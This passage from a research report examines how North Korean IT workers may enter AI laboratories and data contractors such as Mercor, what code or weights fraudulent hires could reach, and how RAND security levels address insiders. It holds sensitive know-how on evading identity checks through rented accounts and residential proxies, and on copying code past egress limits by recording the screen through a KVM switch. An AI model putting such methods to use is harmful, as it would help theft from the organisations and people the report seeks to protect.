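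### Getting in through a supplier

A worker who comes through a staffing firm can avoid most of this process because the client relies on the firm's checks. Amazon's fraudulent worker came through an outside contractor, according to HR Grapevine (2025).

The staffing firm might be part of the scheme. McKenzie (2026), in *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations*, alleges with high confidence that MageHire, a US company, is a front for a North Korean cell. MageHire says it supplies AI automation and backend engineers to technology start-ups. According to McKenzie, its chief executive is an American facilitator who places operatives with clients under false identities, manages client relationships and makes excuses when a placement goes wrong.

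McKenzie got invited to two workspaces on Slack, an office messaging service, by deceiving members of the cell, and based the report on what they wrote there. The operatives used one workspace to talk among themselves and shared the other with MageHire's chief executive. The shared workspace held more than 190,000 messages by September 2026. A member list placed nine active operatives in the Chinese cities of Shenyang and Dalian. The records are detailed, but the conclusion that MageHire is a front is one researcher's reading of them and doesn't have the standing of a court record.

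If McKenzie is right, the cell assigned client interviews to "callers", chosen for their spoken English, and technical work to developers. One new caller, known as Jasmine, had no technical skills and had never been to an interview. Within days of her arrival, the cell had given her a persona and booked her a meeting with a client's chief executive. Developers already working for that client would do the job. Such a meeting tests conversation more than competence, and an AI laboratory's research interview would be much harder for her.

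The cell had also prepared about 1,200 identities, all female, in a workbook with tabs for eight countries. The cell generated employment histories with an AI prompt that excluded American companies, apparently because a North American employer would find foreign ones harder to check.

The evidence for simpler versions of the method is better. According to the Justice Department's account of the court documents, the shell companies in the Massachusetts case had no employees or operations and existed only to make the workers look legitimate and collect their pay. Nisos (2025) found that workers linked to North Korea appeared to be setting up fake software companies to win freelance contracts. MageHire would be more elaborate, because it allegedly had an American at the top who dealt with real clients over several years.

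AI start-ups are plausible customers for the engineers that MageHire advertises, and a start-up's own customers could be exposed too. McKenzie says two of the operatives billed for work on Okta and Auth0, which control who can log in, for customers of their main client. One of the two admitted to colleagues that he had no experience with Auth0. A customer like these might have a North Korean worker configuring its logins without having hired the worker or heard of the staffing firm.

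None of the success rates above measures this route well. Material watches hiring at the organisations it monitors, and a supplier's worker may never go through that process. For an AI laboratory with strict interviews and many outside contractors, the 43% calculation could therefore be too high for its staff while leaving out the contractors, who may be the easiest way in.

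## Have North Korean workers joined the workforce that produces AI training data?

North Korean workers have probably joined this workforce, but nobody has published proof. The main evidence concerns Mercor, a data contractor that has worked for OpenAI and Anthropic. Former employees say they suspected that North Koreans were working there under stolen identities. Much of what they describe fits North Korean IT workers, but it also fits a far larger group of people who rent or buy accounts to get better-paid annotation work.

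### What former Mercor employees allege

The allegations appear in *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi*, the Croatian edition of an April 2026 Forbes report by Rashi Shrivastava. More than a dozen former employees described problems at the company, and five of them spoke of North Korean operatives. Forbes names none of the five, and it attributes some details more precisely than others.

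| Allegation or statement | Source given by Forbes |
|---|---|
| From November 2024, there were suspicions that North Korean operatives were using stolen identities to get past Mercor's checks | Five former employees |
| Some of them worked on projects for American AI laboratories such as Anthropic | No separate source |
| Staff called them "NK" and considered them among the best at coding tasks | No separate source |
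| They worked as much as 80 hours a week and delivered excellent code | One source |
| One of the first suspects was a trusted project lead, whom Mercor dismissed after fraud-detection systems supported the suspicion | No separate source |
| Two candidates' interview videos showed the same office-like room | One former employee, who reviewed the videos |
| Mercor now uses the identity-checking company Persona and has some of the best fraud detection in the industry | Mercor |

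The five people's accounts are fairly convincing evidence that the suspicion existed inside Mercor, but weaker evidence that it was correct. Colleagues often hear about a fraud investigation from one another, so all five could be repeating one person's conclusion.

The interview videos are the most concrete detail. The former employee expected a candidate in a home office but saw several people in the background, all wearing identical headsets. Another candidate's video showed the same scene from a different angle. This is hard to explain if the two candidates were strangers working from home, but the videos don't show where the room was or who ran it.

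The allegation about the project lead is the most serious, since a lead normally sees more of a project than the people who do its tasks. Forbes doesn't describe what the fraud-detection systems found. These systems can detect that someone is hiding their location or using another person's documents, but neither would prove that the person was North Korean.

It is also unclear whether the lead was a Mercor employee or a contractor. Mercor's "strategic project leads" manage budgets and hire the experts who produce the data, so a fraudulent lead could have brought in other people. In a separate case, Mercor dismissed an employee running a project for Anthropic who had allegedly hired his father and brother as experts and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. A former employee told Gazetteer SF (*New troubles at Mercor*) that the father did most of the project. Mercor says it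 recovered the money and that no client lost any. Nobody has alleged a North Korean connection, but if the account is right, one manager could choose who worked for an AI laboratory without anyone noticing for months.

After the suspicions arose, Mercor tested several identity-verification systems and set up a team to fight fraud. Forbes doesn't report Mercor confirming or denying that it had North Korean workers. The anti-fraud measures would make sense against any kind of false account, so they are weak evidence of who was using the accounts.

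### The trade in verified accounts

Data contractors generally pay the going rate in the worker's country, so the same task can earn much more on a Spanish account than on a Kenyan one. Some projects also accept workers from only a few countries. This has created a market in accounts that have already passed an identity check.

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, by Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, gives the most detailed description of the market. It focuses on Outlier, an annotation platform owned by the data contractor Scale AI. To open an account there, a worker gives a name and address, confirms a phone number, supplies identity and tax documents, and sets up payment. The account is then "ready to task", and its owner can sell it or rent it to a "tasker" in another country for a share of the pay.

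The reporters posed as "Bartolome", a man with a Spanish phone number and residence papers, to see how such accounts are created. Someone called Felix, who used a Kenyan number, asked for Bartolome's details and began to register an Outlier account in his name. Felix appeared to be in Spain because he used a residential proxy, which routes internet traffic through an ordinary home connection. Platforms often recognise and block commercial VPNs, the better-known alternative, because their addresses are public knowledge. Outlier messaged Bartolome's phone to ask him to upload his photo ID, and the reporters stopped there.

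Felix apparently needed a real Spanish resident only for the phone and the ID. The test doesn't show whether the finished account would have survived Outlier's later checks. Felix said he obtained ten accounts a day, but as a dealer he has reason to exaggerate.

Some dealers take payment for accounts they never deliver. When Bartolome tried to buy one, the seller took $70, then another $30 for a supposed anti-fraud extension, then asked for $50 more and never handed over the password. The number of advertisements must therefore overstate the number of accounts that buyers receive. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reports at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to real and fake annotation accounts. After Business Insider alerted Meta, Facebook's owner, the company removed about 40 groups and pieces of content. Because that figure counts groups and pieces of content together,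 it doesn't show how many of the groups were removed.

Most of the known buyers and taskers are annotators who want better pay or have lost access to the work. In a second test, AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as a Romanian account owner who would pay a tasker 40% of the earnings. Six Kenyans responded. One, Victor, said he worked on a Canadian account whose owner gave him 50%. Many Kenyans had learned annotation on Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, which left Kenya in March 2024.

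Ukoh (2026), in the opinion piece *How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle*, describes something similar in Nigeria, where workers quietly evaded Outlier's country restrictions until TikTok creators published instructions. The platform then demanded government ID and froze thousands of accounts. According to *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, some annotators also keep several accounts in case a platform suspends one for breaking its rules.

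None of these people has a known link to North Korea. A Kenyan mathematician who rents an Italian account is mostly trying to get paid at the Italian rate. AlgorithmWatch suspects that some account dealers belong to criminal networks, though, and one member of the WhatsApp group invited Bartolome to join a credit card fraud.

North Korean workers rent accounts on freelance platforms too, as the FBI alert warned. Heiner, a researcher with the cybersecurity group Security Alliance, examined files and conversations from accounts that North Korean workers ran. Some of the workers acted as recruiters, approaching people through Upwork, Freelancer, GitHub and a website for disabled people and asking them to register accounts or lend existing ones.

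A recruited person completes the identity check, which on Upwork means holding an ID document next to their face. They then hand over the password or install software that lets the North Korean worker control their computer. Remote control is harder to detect than a residential proxy because the traffic comes from the account owner's own computer and home connection. Heiner found that the workers usually kept 80% of the earnings and gave 20% to the person who lent the account.

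On those terms, annotation could be worth a North Korean team's time. The advertisement that led one worker to Mercor offered at least $45 an hour. An account that billed 80 hours a week at that rate would earn about $15,600 a month, or about $12,500 after the owner's 20%. That would meet the $10,000 monthly quota that US prosecutors described in the Missouri case. The calculation assumes steady work, which annotators often don't get, but a team could spread the risk over several accounts.

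Heiner's examples come from platforms for freelance programming and similar jobs. They show that North Korean workers know how to borrow verified accounts, but not that anyone has done so at a data contractor.

### Was it a North Korean team or an account-sharing business?

The shared room in the Mercor videos does little to show whether the workers were North Korean. North Korean workers often live and work in small groups, but so do commercial taskers. Mugo, one of AlgorithmWatch's Kenyan contacts, said that he managed a team and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. An outsourcing company that had bought its headsets in bulk would look much the same on video. If both kinds of team are about equally likely to share a room, the room doesn't help tell them apart.

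The long hours aren't conclusive either. Eighty hours a week is about eleven and a half hours a day, seven days a week. Forbes reports that Mercor's own staff commonly worked from nine to nine, six days a week, which is 72 hours. One determined person could manage 80, and two people sharing an account could do it easily. An account that was active almost nonstop would be stronger evidence. Heiner describes a North Korean worker who got a Ukrainian collaborator's Upwork account blocked for excessive activity after working for at least 19 hours.

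The quality of the code points slightly towards North Korea, whose IT workers are often professional programmers. But skilled programmers in many countries have the same reason to rent an American account. Victor also told AlgorithmWatch that poor work gets accounts suspended, so the people who last on false accounts will tend to be good at the job, wherever they are from.

Records that outsiders can't see would be much better evidence. Payments might lead to bank accounts or cryptocurrency wallets that investigators have already tied to North Korea. A device or internet address might match one used by a persona that a security company had already attributed to North Korea. How the money is split could also be a clue, since the North Koreans whom Heiner studied kept 80% while AlgorithmWatch's taskers discussed 40% or 50%. But those figures come from one researcher's files and a handful of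 chats about different platforms, so the split isn't a reliable test by itself.

Asking the person whose name was on the account would also help. Forbes's sources describe stolen identities, whereas a tasker using someone else's account usually has the owner's consent. This test isn't completely reliable, because someone who buys an account from a dealer may never have dealt with the owner.

Mercor's payment records may be incomplete for the period that matters most. A former employee told Gazetteer SF that the company had no policies on payments, expenses or human resources until it raised money in October 2025. The same article reports that the manager of the Anthropic project often paid contractors through the payment app Venmo and logged the payments as "special bonuses". One former employee said this was an open secret for most of 2025. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, said that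 the founders hadn't known about it and that the company had updated its policies as it grew. Any payments made this way to suspected North Koreans would be harder to trace.

Several basic facts remain unpublished, including how many people staff suspected, how long they stayed, which projects they worked on and why anyone concluded they were North Korean in particular. Mercor doesn't appear to have said whether it told its clients or the FBI. No court document appears to identify Mercor as a victim, though this is weak evidence because indictments often leave victims unnamed.

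Even without the details from former employees, it would be surprising if no North Korean worker had got in. Mercor had evaluated 468,000 applicants by February 2025, according to Contrary Research, and it claims to accept 1–2% of its talent pool, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*. If one applicant in 1,000 was a North Korean persona, and Mercor accepted these personas at the same rate as everyone else, it would have accepted about five to nine. The one in 1,000 is a guess, but not an unreasonably high one given how many applications the Nisos cell sent.

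It therefore seems more likely than not that some North Koreans have worked for Mercor, and very likely that organised groups have worked there under false identities. It is much less certain whether the people staff called "NK" came from North Korea.

### Why annotation is easier to enter than a laboratory

Data contractors recruit too many people to know them all personally. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 graduates, according to beSpacific.

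A worker who uses the name Katya describes applying to Mercor in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). A LinkedIn advertisement led her to a Mercor page for an on-camera interview with an AI called Melvin. She closed the page because it looked like a scam, but returned some weeks later and answered Melvin's questions about her résumé. Mercor then offered her work on condition that she sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. She joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing questions for a chatbot and criteria for grading the answers. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client".

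Her project stopped after two days. Mercor soon offered her another, and the online briefing began on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. A laboratory spends weeks finding out who a researcher is when it hires one, while Mercor mainly needed to know whether she could start.

Automated interviews are common across the industry. Bianet describes AI avatars that assess the technical depth of an applicant's answers, count filler words and measure the pace of speech. Such an interview does little to stop a team like the one McKenzie observed, which sends a "caller" to the interview and has others do the work. Fortune (2026) reports that North Korean teams also have specialists for résumés. The team may not need the caller again after the interview, because an annotator may never speak to the client.

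One advantage of automated interviews for the employer is that they leave a recording. A manager who interviews two candidates a month apart might not notice the same wall behind them. Mercor's reviewer discovered the shared room by comparing the videos.

The 1–2% acceptance rate offers less protection than it seems to, because it reflects competition for the work, not whether applicants are who they claim to be. Bianet found people with doctorates who couldn't get a contract and saw no pattern in who did. A team with many personas can tolerate that unpredictability. If 100 personas applied and each independently had a 1–2% chance, the chance of at least one getting in would be between 63% and 87%.

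Data contractors check identity most thoroughly when a worker registers, and after that they mainly monitor the account. AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who had signed up were the ones doing the tasks. Outlier didn't answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting and that it also uses behavioural signals and fraud detection.

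Outlier monitors workers with Hubstaff, a program that takes screenshots of their browsers, according to Qubit's *Emberek százezrei kapnak fizetést azért, hogy a te családi Facebook-fotóid alapján tanítsák* (2026), which summarises a Guardian investigation based on ten workers. This monitoring is intrusive, but screenshots of open pages don't show who is at the keyboard.

Outlier appears to have added biometric checks, which compare physical features such as a face with a stored record. The privacy group noyb objected to these checks, among other things, in five complaints against Scale AI, according to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*, a summary credited to ChatGPT. A check at registration wouldn't stop account renting, since the owner can complete it before handing over the account. The platform would have to repeat it during the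 work. A 2026 breach at Mercor may also have given impersonators new material. Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reports that the breach appears to have exposed ID documents along with face and voice data.

Annotation work is also split into small tasks. Contractors judge workers largely by whether each task meets the client's standard, so they have little reason to look closely at a skilled impostor. Projects end without warning and workers come and go, so someone who suddenly disappears attracts little attention. But an infiltrator who gets two days on a project for an unnamed client has little time to learn anything and can't rely on the income.

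North Korean workers are hard to exclude because so many companies are involved. SOMO, a Dutch research centre, counted almost 500 companies that collect and label data for AI, according to Tech Policy Press. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. An applicant rejected by one contractor can use the same persona to apply to the next, which has no obvious reason to know about the rejection. Account renting adds a layer of subcontracting that neither the contractor nor its client has agreed to. The client may then be three or four steps away from the person who wrote its training data.

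### Reports about other data contractors

Scale AI has the best-documented problem with false accounts, but the published evidence doesn't link that problem to North Korea. Business Insider saw internal documents showing that the company had fought fraudulent and duplicate accounts and VPN misuse for years. To reduce cheating, it had barred users in some countries from projects. Such a ban may increase demand for rented accounts, since people who had been working legitimately need someone else's identity to continue.

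No similar allegation about North Koreans appears to have become public for Mercor's competitors Surge, Turing, micro1 or Handshake. The difference may partly reflect who has talked to reporters. The Mercor allegations came out because Forbes was interviewing former employees about an embezzlement case and a company culture that many of them disliked. A competitor with happier former staff could have had the same problem without it becoming public.

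Contractors may also have more reason than most employers to keep such cases quiet. SOMO found that a single large technology company can account for 48% of a data firm's profits, according to Tech Policy Press. Such a firm would risk nearly half its profits by announcing that a North Korean had worked on that client's project.

If other contractors do have North Korean workers, those workers are most likely to be on coding projects, which need the skills they already sell elsewhere. They may become able to get medical and business annotation work too, because their job fraud has spread to healthcare and sales, as The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) also reports.

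## What code and model weights could a fraudulent hire reach?

Most fraudulent hires at an AI developer could probably read internal documents and a lot of source code, but few could copy the weights of its best model. Even without the weights, a hire might be able to take the training methods behind that model, which may fit in a file no bigger than a phone photo.

No AI developer appears to have published what staff in each job can access, so any job-by-job description is partly guesswork. It has to draw on how software companies usually grant access and on the benchmarks in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. The report defines five security levels. A company at level 1 can probably keep out amateurs, and one at level 5 could plausibly keep out the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

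### Access by job

A recruiter, an office manager or an IT help-desk contractor normally gets email, chat and the documents shared with all staff. These accounts shouldn't give access to source code, but careless sharing can matter more than the job title, as Material Security's inventory of open files showed. A document explaining why a training run failed could easily sit in a folder that everyone can read. Help-desk workers may also be able to reset a colleague's password or register a new phone for login codes. RAND illustrates how far outside suppliers can reach with the 2022 breach of Okta, in which the attackers got in through a vendor with access to Okta's systems.

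Companies usually keep support staff out of the code by restricting access to members of an engineering group. At RAND's level 1, least privilege means only that the company has a few predefined roles, such as engineering, human resources and IT. Those roles keep a recruiter out of the code but may give every engineer the same access.

Product engineers build the apps and services that customers use to access a model. They can normally access the product's source code, its test systems, some customer records and the keys that let the product send requests to the model. They can use the model without having access to its weights, because the requests go to a separate system that returns only the model's output. To get further, they would need access to the research code or to the machines that run the model.

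*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that internal AI tools, such as coding assistants with wide access to a company's code, might bypass that separation by showing users material they aren't authorised to open. Product code can also be valuable because it may include scaffolding, the software built around a model to improve its performance. Scaffolding techniques are fairly cheap to apply to a publicly available model.

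A product engineer could also save an unreleased model's answers and train another model to imitate them. RAND lists this method, called distillation, among the ways to steal a model's abilities without reaching its weights. Paying customers can try it on released models, so an insider's main advantages would be earlier access and perhaps looser limits on use.

Infrastructure engineers maintain the chip clusters, storage, network and software used to deploy new models. Their accounts normally give them access to configuration files, deployment tools and many of the credentials that programs use to reach other systems. An engineer who controls which programs run on a machine with the weights loaded may be able to run one that copies them, even without permission to open the weight files. The main obstacles are a colleague's review of each change and storage keys that the engineer doesn't control.

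At level 2, RAND puts code and settings that affect security in the same sensitive category as the weights. The company must log every use and require a physical security key, a device the worker plugs in to prove who they are. The key would stop a thief who had only a stolen password, but it would do less against a laptop farm, where a facilitator could leave the key in the laptop and touch it whenever the worker asked.

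Researchers' accounts normally give them access to the training code, experiment results, intermediate versions of models, and the settings for each training run. At RAND's level 2, everyone on the relevant development team may have direct access to the weights, and researchers may copy them to other company servers if the same protections apply there. At level 3, researchers have to work through software that makes copying the weights difficult. A researcher could then test a model or train it further without being able to download it.

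Laboratories may be less strict in practice than the benchmarks. RAND rules out keeping weights on laptops from level 2 upwards, but the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. The speaker expects laboratories increasingly to confine them to data centres.

The administrators of the systems that hold the weights have the most access. They can grant access to others, manage encryption keys and perhaps change what the systems record. Only other people and separate systems can restrain them, so some companies require a second person to approve sensitive requests, and RAND wants logs that nobody can edit.

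Two-person approval works only if the two people aren't working together. Suppose 20 people can approve requests for the weights, and two of them belong to the same North Korean team. If the system picks the approver at random, a request from one has a 1-in-19 chance of reaching the other. If the requester can choose the approver, the two can approve each other's requests every time. This risk is worth considering because one North Korean worker allegedly recommended another in a case in Serbia, though getting two workers into such trusted jobs would be very hard.

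The jobs North Korean workers usually get come with access near the lowest level. Okta found mostly ordinary software development roles, and Amazon's fraudulent worker was a systems development contractor. A worker who stayed for a year might collect more permissions as the work changed, particularly if nobody removed the old ones. A small start-up may have almost no separation between levels of access.

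### Why weights are harder to remove than code

Model weights are very large files. If a model has 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and each takes up one byte, the file is about 1.05 terabytes. A connection of 100 megabits a second carries 12.5 million bytes a second, so transferring the file takes a little over 23 hours.

With an egress limit of one gigabyte a day on the system that holds the weights, the same transfer would take 1,050 days, or nearly three years. The limit is only an illustration, as laboratories don't normally publish theirs.

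| What the worker copies | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At one gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, one byte per parameter | 1.05 terabytes | 23 hours | 1,050 days |
| The same weights, rounded to half a byte | 525 gigabytes | Under 12 hours | 525 days |
| A large collection of source code | 2 gigabytes | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 2 days |
| Algorithmic code and notes | 5 megabytes | 0.4 seconds | 0.5% of one day's limit |

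A thief who could run software where the weights are stored might halve the transfer time by rounding them more coarsely, which shrinks the file but makes the model somewhat worse. At one gigabyte a day, the transfer would still take about 17 months.

The longer a worker can go unnoticed, the lower the daily limit needs to be. In the California defence contractor case, someone overseas had access to the company's files for up to 74 days. At 15 gigabytes a day, that is long enough to remove the whole 1.05-terabyte file. A limit of 100 gigabytes a day, which might seem strict to a team that moves huge datasets, would let the file out in less than 11 days.

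The limit must also cover every way the file could leave the company. If it applies to each account separately, ten accounts can copy the file out ten times as fast. If the company keeps another copy on an ordinary server, the thief can take that one. A copy on a laptop is at even greater risk, because a facilitator has the machine at home. A portable drive that writes 500 megabytes a second could copy 1.05 terabytes in 35 minutes, unless the company has blocked such drives. Few laptops have room for a model that large, but many could hold a smaller one.

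Code is too small to be protected in this way. Five megabytes of plain text is about 100,000 lines at 50 characters each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a complete custom training pipeline as tens of thousands of lines, so a whole pipeline could pass under the limit on the first day. Many of the most useful ideas are far shorter. A few sentences may be enough to explain a training adjustment that a team spent months looking for.

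A worker might not need to send a file. Where a laptop farm uses a KVM switch, the facilitator's internet connection carries the screen image abroad, so the company's egress limit does not apply to it. If a screen shows 50 lines of code, 10,000 lines fill 200 screens, which someone scrolling to a new screen every five seconds can record in about 17 minutes. Software on the laptop that blocks copying or screenshots may not detect the recording, because it takes place on another machine.

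Recording the screen is almost useless for copying weights. With 5,000 characters to a screen and two characters for each byte, the weights would fill 420 million screens. At one screen a second, recording them would take more than 13 years. A program could make this much faster by displaying the data as denser patterns, but the worker would first have to get the weights to a machine where that program could run.

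Stolen weights work as soon as the thief has suitable hardware, and they save the thief the cost of training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Methods can be very valuable but go out of date quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

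### Which security levels cover insiders

Each of RAND's five security levels is a set of measures meant to stop attackers of a certain strength. RAND based the levels on interviews with more than 30 experts, including security staff at AI laboratories and national security officials. It also collected 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting unpatched software to armed break-ins, and asked which attackers could use each one.

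RAND's threat model doesn't include insiders until level 3, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at level 2. A company could therefore meet the level 2 benchmark in full and still have little protection against an engineer it had hired under a false name.

Level 3 is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders with limited resources. It requires developers to give fewer people access to the weights, use interfaces that resist copying, run a programme to detect malicious insiders and have two independent layers of security. Level 4 is meant to stop standard operations by capable states, which RAND describes as roughly equivalent to 100 specialists working for a year on a budget of up to $10 million. It adds hardware-enforced limits on output and requires four independent layers of security.

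Level 5 requires eight layers. It also requires storage with no connection to the outside world, except where the model is in service. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve Level 5.

The level a company needs against a North Korean IT worker depends on what the worker does with the access. A worker who only wants wages, and perhaps copies some files before leaving, is the kind of insider level 3 is meant to handle. If the worker passes the login to one of the state's hacking groups, the company has an insider with professional support and probably needs level 4.

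RAND considers operatives who join a company under instructions, which it calls candidate placement. It describes this as much more costly than recruiting an existing employee, and its examples include Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union. North Korea's scheme has very different economics because its workers pay for themselves while they are in place, so the state could afford to wait for one of them to get a useful position. However, most have prepared for programming jobs in general, not for jobs close to a laboratory's model weights.

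Some experts told RAND that weights can't be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They also disagreed about egress limits. Supporters said the limits could prevent theft without much trouble for legitimate users, while opponents called them ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic supports the claim that limits could prevent theft of large files, provided they cover every copy, but it doesn't measure how much ordinary research would suffer.

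The 2026 work by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also from RAND, extends the levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. It draws on 20 experts and expands the list of attack methods to 44. The experts consistently ranked human intelligence as the top threat, a category that covers bribery, planted employees and people who say too much at a conference.

Protecting insights depends mainly on compartments, which are groups of people and systems that can't see one another's work. At level 2, teams informally share sensitive research only with those who need it. Level 3 makes the compartments official and adds screening of new hires. Level 4 separates them with encryption, so a planted employee can reach only one area of research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard this as the main structural defence against planted employees, because they are hard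 to detect.

The measures for remote work would affect fraudulent hires directly. Level 4 restricts work from home to approved fixed locations, and level 5 bans remote work on protected insights. The level 4 rule alone wouldn't exclude a laptop farm, since the laptop does stay at one American address. The company would also need to check who was controlling it. Level 5 would stop the method, but it also involves security clearances, travel restrictions and possibly living quarters on site. Few AI developers are likely to accept that for their whole research staff.

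### What laboratories say they do

Anthropic introduced stronger protections as a precaution when it released its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, though it hadn't established that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its fairly detailed public account of these controls, describes measures to protect model weights against attackers who don't work for a state. Anthropic's "AI safety levels" are its own scale, so its level 3 isn't necessarily equivalent to RAND's.

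Anthropic said it used more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to weights, stricter management of changes to its systems, and lists of approved programs that restrict what can run on staff computers. These lists should block the remote-control software that some laptop farms install. A hardware KVM switch could still work, because the laptop may detect it as an ordinary keyboard and monitor.

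Anthropic had also introduced what it called preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth. Unusual traffic from the systems that hold weights can trigger a block, and the weights' large size makes their theft easier to spot. The company expected to later lower the limits enough to make it very difficult even for an attacker who had broken deep into its systems to remove the weights before being detected. It didn't publish the limits in force in May 2025.

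The announcement listed protection against "more sophisticated insider threats" as continuing work. Anthropic's policy at the time defined a sophisticated insider as an employee who had lasting access to systems that process weights, or could request temporary access. The policy's level 3 security standard did not have to protect against such employees. It would generally cover threats from a support worker or product engineer, but not from an infrastructure engineer or researcher with access to those systems. Anthropic's account is now well over a year old, so the company may have closed this gap since.

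OpenAI said in June 2024 that access to storage containing sensitive weights needed approval from more than one person, and that its research systems could send traffic only to approved internet destinations. The destination rule can block a transfer to an unknown server, whatever the size of the file. It is weaker if the approved list includes a service where the worker also has a private account.

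These descriptions come from the companies themselves, and neither is detailed enough for an outsider to test the controls. In both, the strongest measures protect model weights. A fraudulent hire with authorized access to research code could still display it on a screen in a laptop farm, and neither company's published measures would obviously prevent this.

### Two insiders who allegedly took files

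Two American cases show how this kind of copying can happen at large AI developers. Neither involves a North Korean worker or a false identity.

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to US prosecutors, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The charges concerned files about the chips and software that run Google's AI data centres, not model weights. Prosecutors said he avoided immediate detection partly by copying text into a notes app on his work laptop and uploading the notes as PDFs.

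Google discovered those uploads in December 2023, about 19 months after they began. A thousand files over a year is about three a day. At one megabyte each, they would use 0.3% of a one-gigabyte daily egress limit, so bandwidth monitoring would have been unlikely to detect them. An office job doesn't guarantee that the employee is in the building either. Prosecutors also said that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office in the United States while he was in China.

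In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use what appears to be the same case, as it stood at the 2025 indictment, to illustrate the risk from former employees.

The xAI case is civil, and the evidence is less settled. In August 2025 the company sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential material about its Grok chatbot to a personal system in July, shortly before he resigned. xAI confronted him in August, so on its account the copying went unnoticed for a few weeks at most. In September a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for a competitor, but the order didn't decide whether xAI's allegations were true.

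Both companies knew whom they had hired and could take that person to court. An employer that discovered the same copying by someone hired under a false identity could close the account and recover the laptop, but would have little chance of finding the person who had read the files.

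## What could a training-data worker learn or alter?

Gig workers who write or grade training data usually have no account inside the AI laboratory, so they can't open its code or model weights. But they can learn part of what the laboratory wants its next model to do by reading their tasks, and their answers may help train it. Changing the model's behaviour in a chosen way would be much harder than learning from the tasks, and nobody appears to have publicly reported a North Korean worker doing it.

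### What a task reveals

Suppose an accountant's task is to write a difficult question about a tax return, answer it, and list the points a good answer must cover. The accountant learns that the client wants a model better at tax work. The instructions may also explain which mistakes matter most and how many marks to deduct for each. These grading rules reveal more than the subject does, since anyone could guess that an AI laboratory wants its model to understand tax.

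Other tasks involve practice environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts a job and software or a person scores the result. One might contain a copy of an accounting program and a month of invented invoices. Workers who build or test an environment can see which jobs the client hopes to automate and how the client defines success.

A worker who compares two answers may be reading the output of an unreleased model. A competitor could judge how good the model is at a particular skill from a few hundred such answers, but would normally need many more to train another model to imitate it.

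Some workers may also see real customers' conversations. Two ChatGPT users allege in a proposed class action that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. If so, those reviewers can read any personal or business information customers typed into those chats.

Mercor does not tell its experts whose AI they are training, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, but the client's name may still be easy to work out. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that many of Mercor's customers use their own platforms for the work. A login page or a chatbot's description of itself could identify the client.

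### Why the choice of data is a trade secret

Some people at Mercor worried that the suspected North Korean operatives had seen which kinds of data AI companies value most, information that Forbes says is considered a trade secret. It is valuable to competitors because laboratories often have to run expensive experiments to find out which data improve a model. If a laboratory tests 20 kinds of practice problem and only three help, a competitor who learns which three can skip the other 17 tests. The competitor can then pay its own experts to write similar problems instead of stealing the originals.

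A gig worker who completes 50 tasks on a project of 10,000 has seen 0.5% of the data, but probably nearly all the instructions, because everyone on the project needs them. A second account would add little unless it were on a different project with its own instructions. The worker doesn't find out whether the data improved the model, because the laboratory tests that later. A project's sudden end doesn't show this either, since the client may have found the data useless or may have enough of it.

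A project lead manages the budget and so also sees the project's finances. Forbes reported that until October 2025 the pay of Mercor's leads depended partly on profit, and that they received 5% in cash and another 10% in equity on projects with margins above 30%. A lead could therefore presumably work out both what the client paid and what the experts earned. If a client keeps spending more on one skill, it probably found the earlier data useful, which the gig worker couldn't tell.

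Neither kind of worker would need to move much data. A gig worker can photograph or remember a project's instructions, which might be 30 pages long.

### The Mercor breach of March 2026

A breach at Mercor in late March 2026 gives some idea of how much a data contractor holds. The attackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects applications to AI services. Nobody appears to have alleged that a fraudulent hire was involved.

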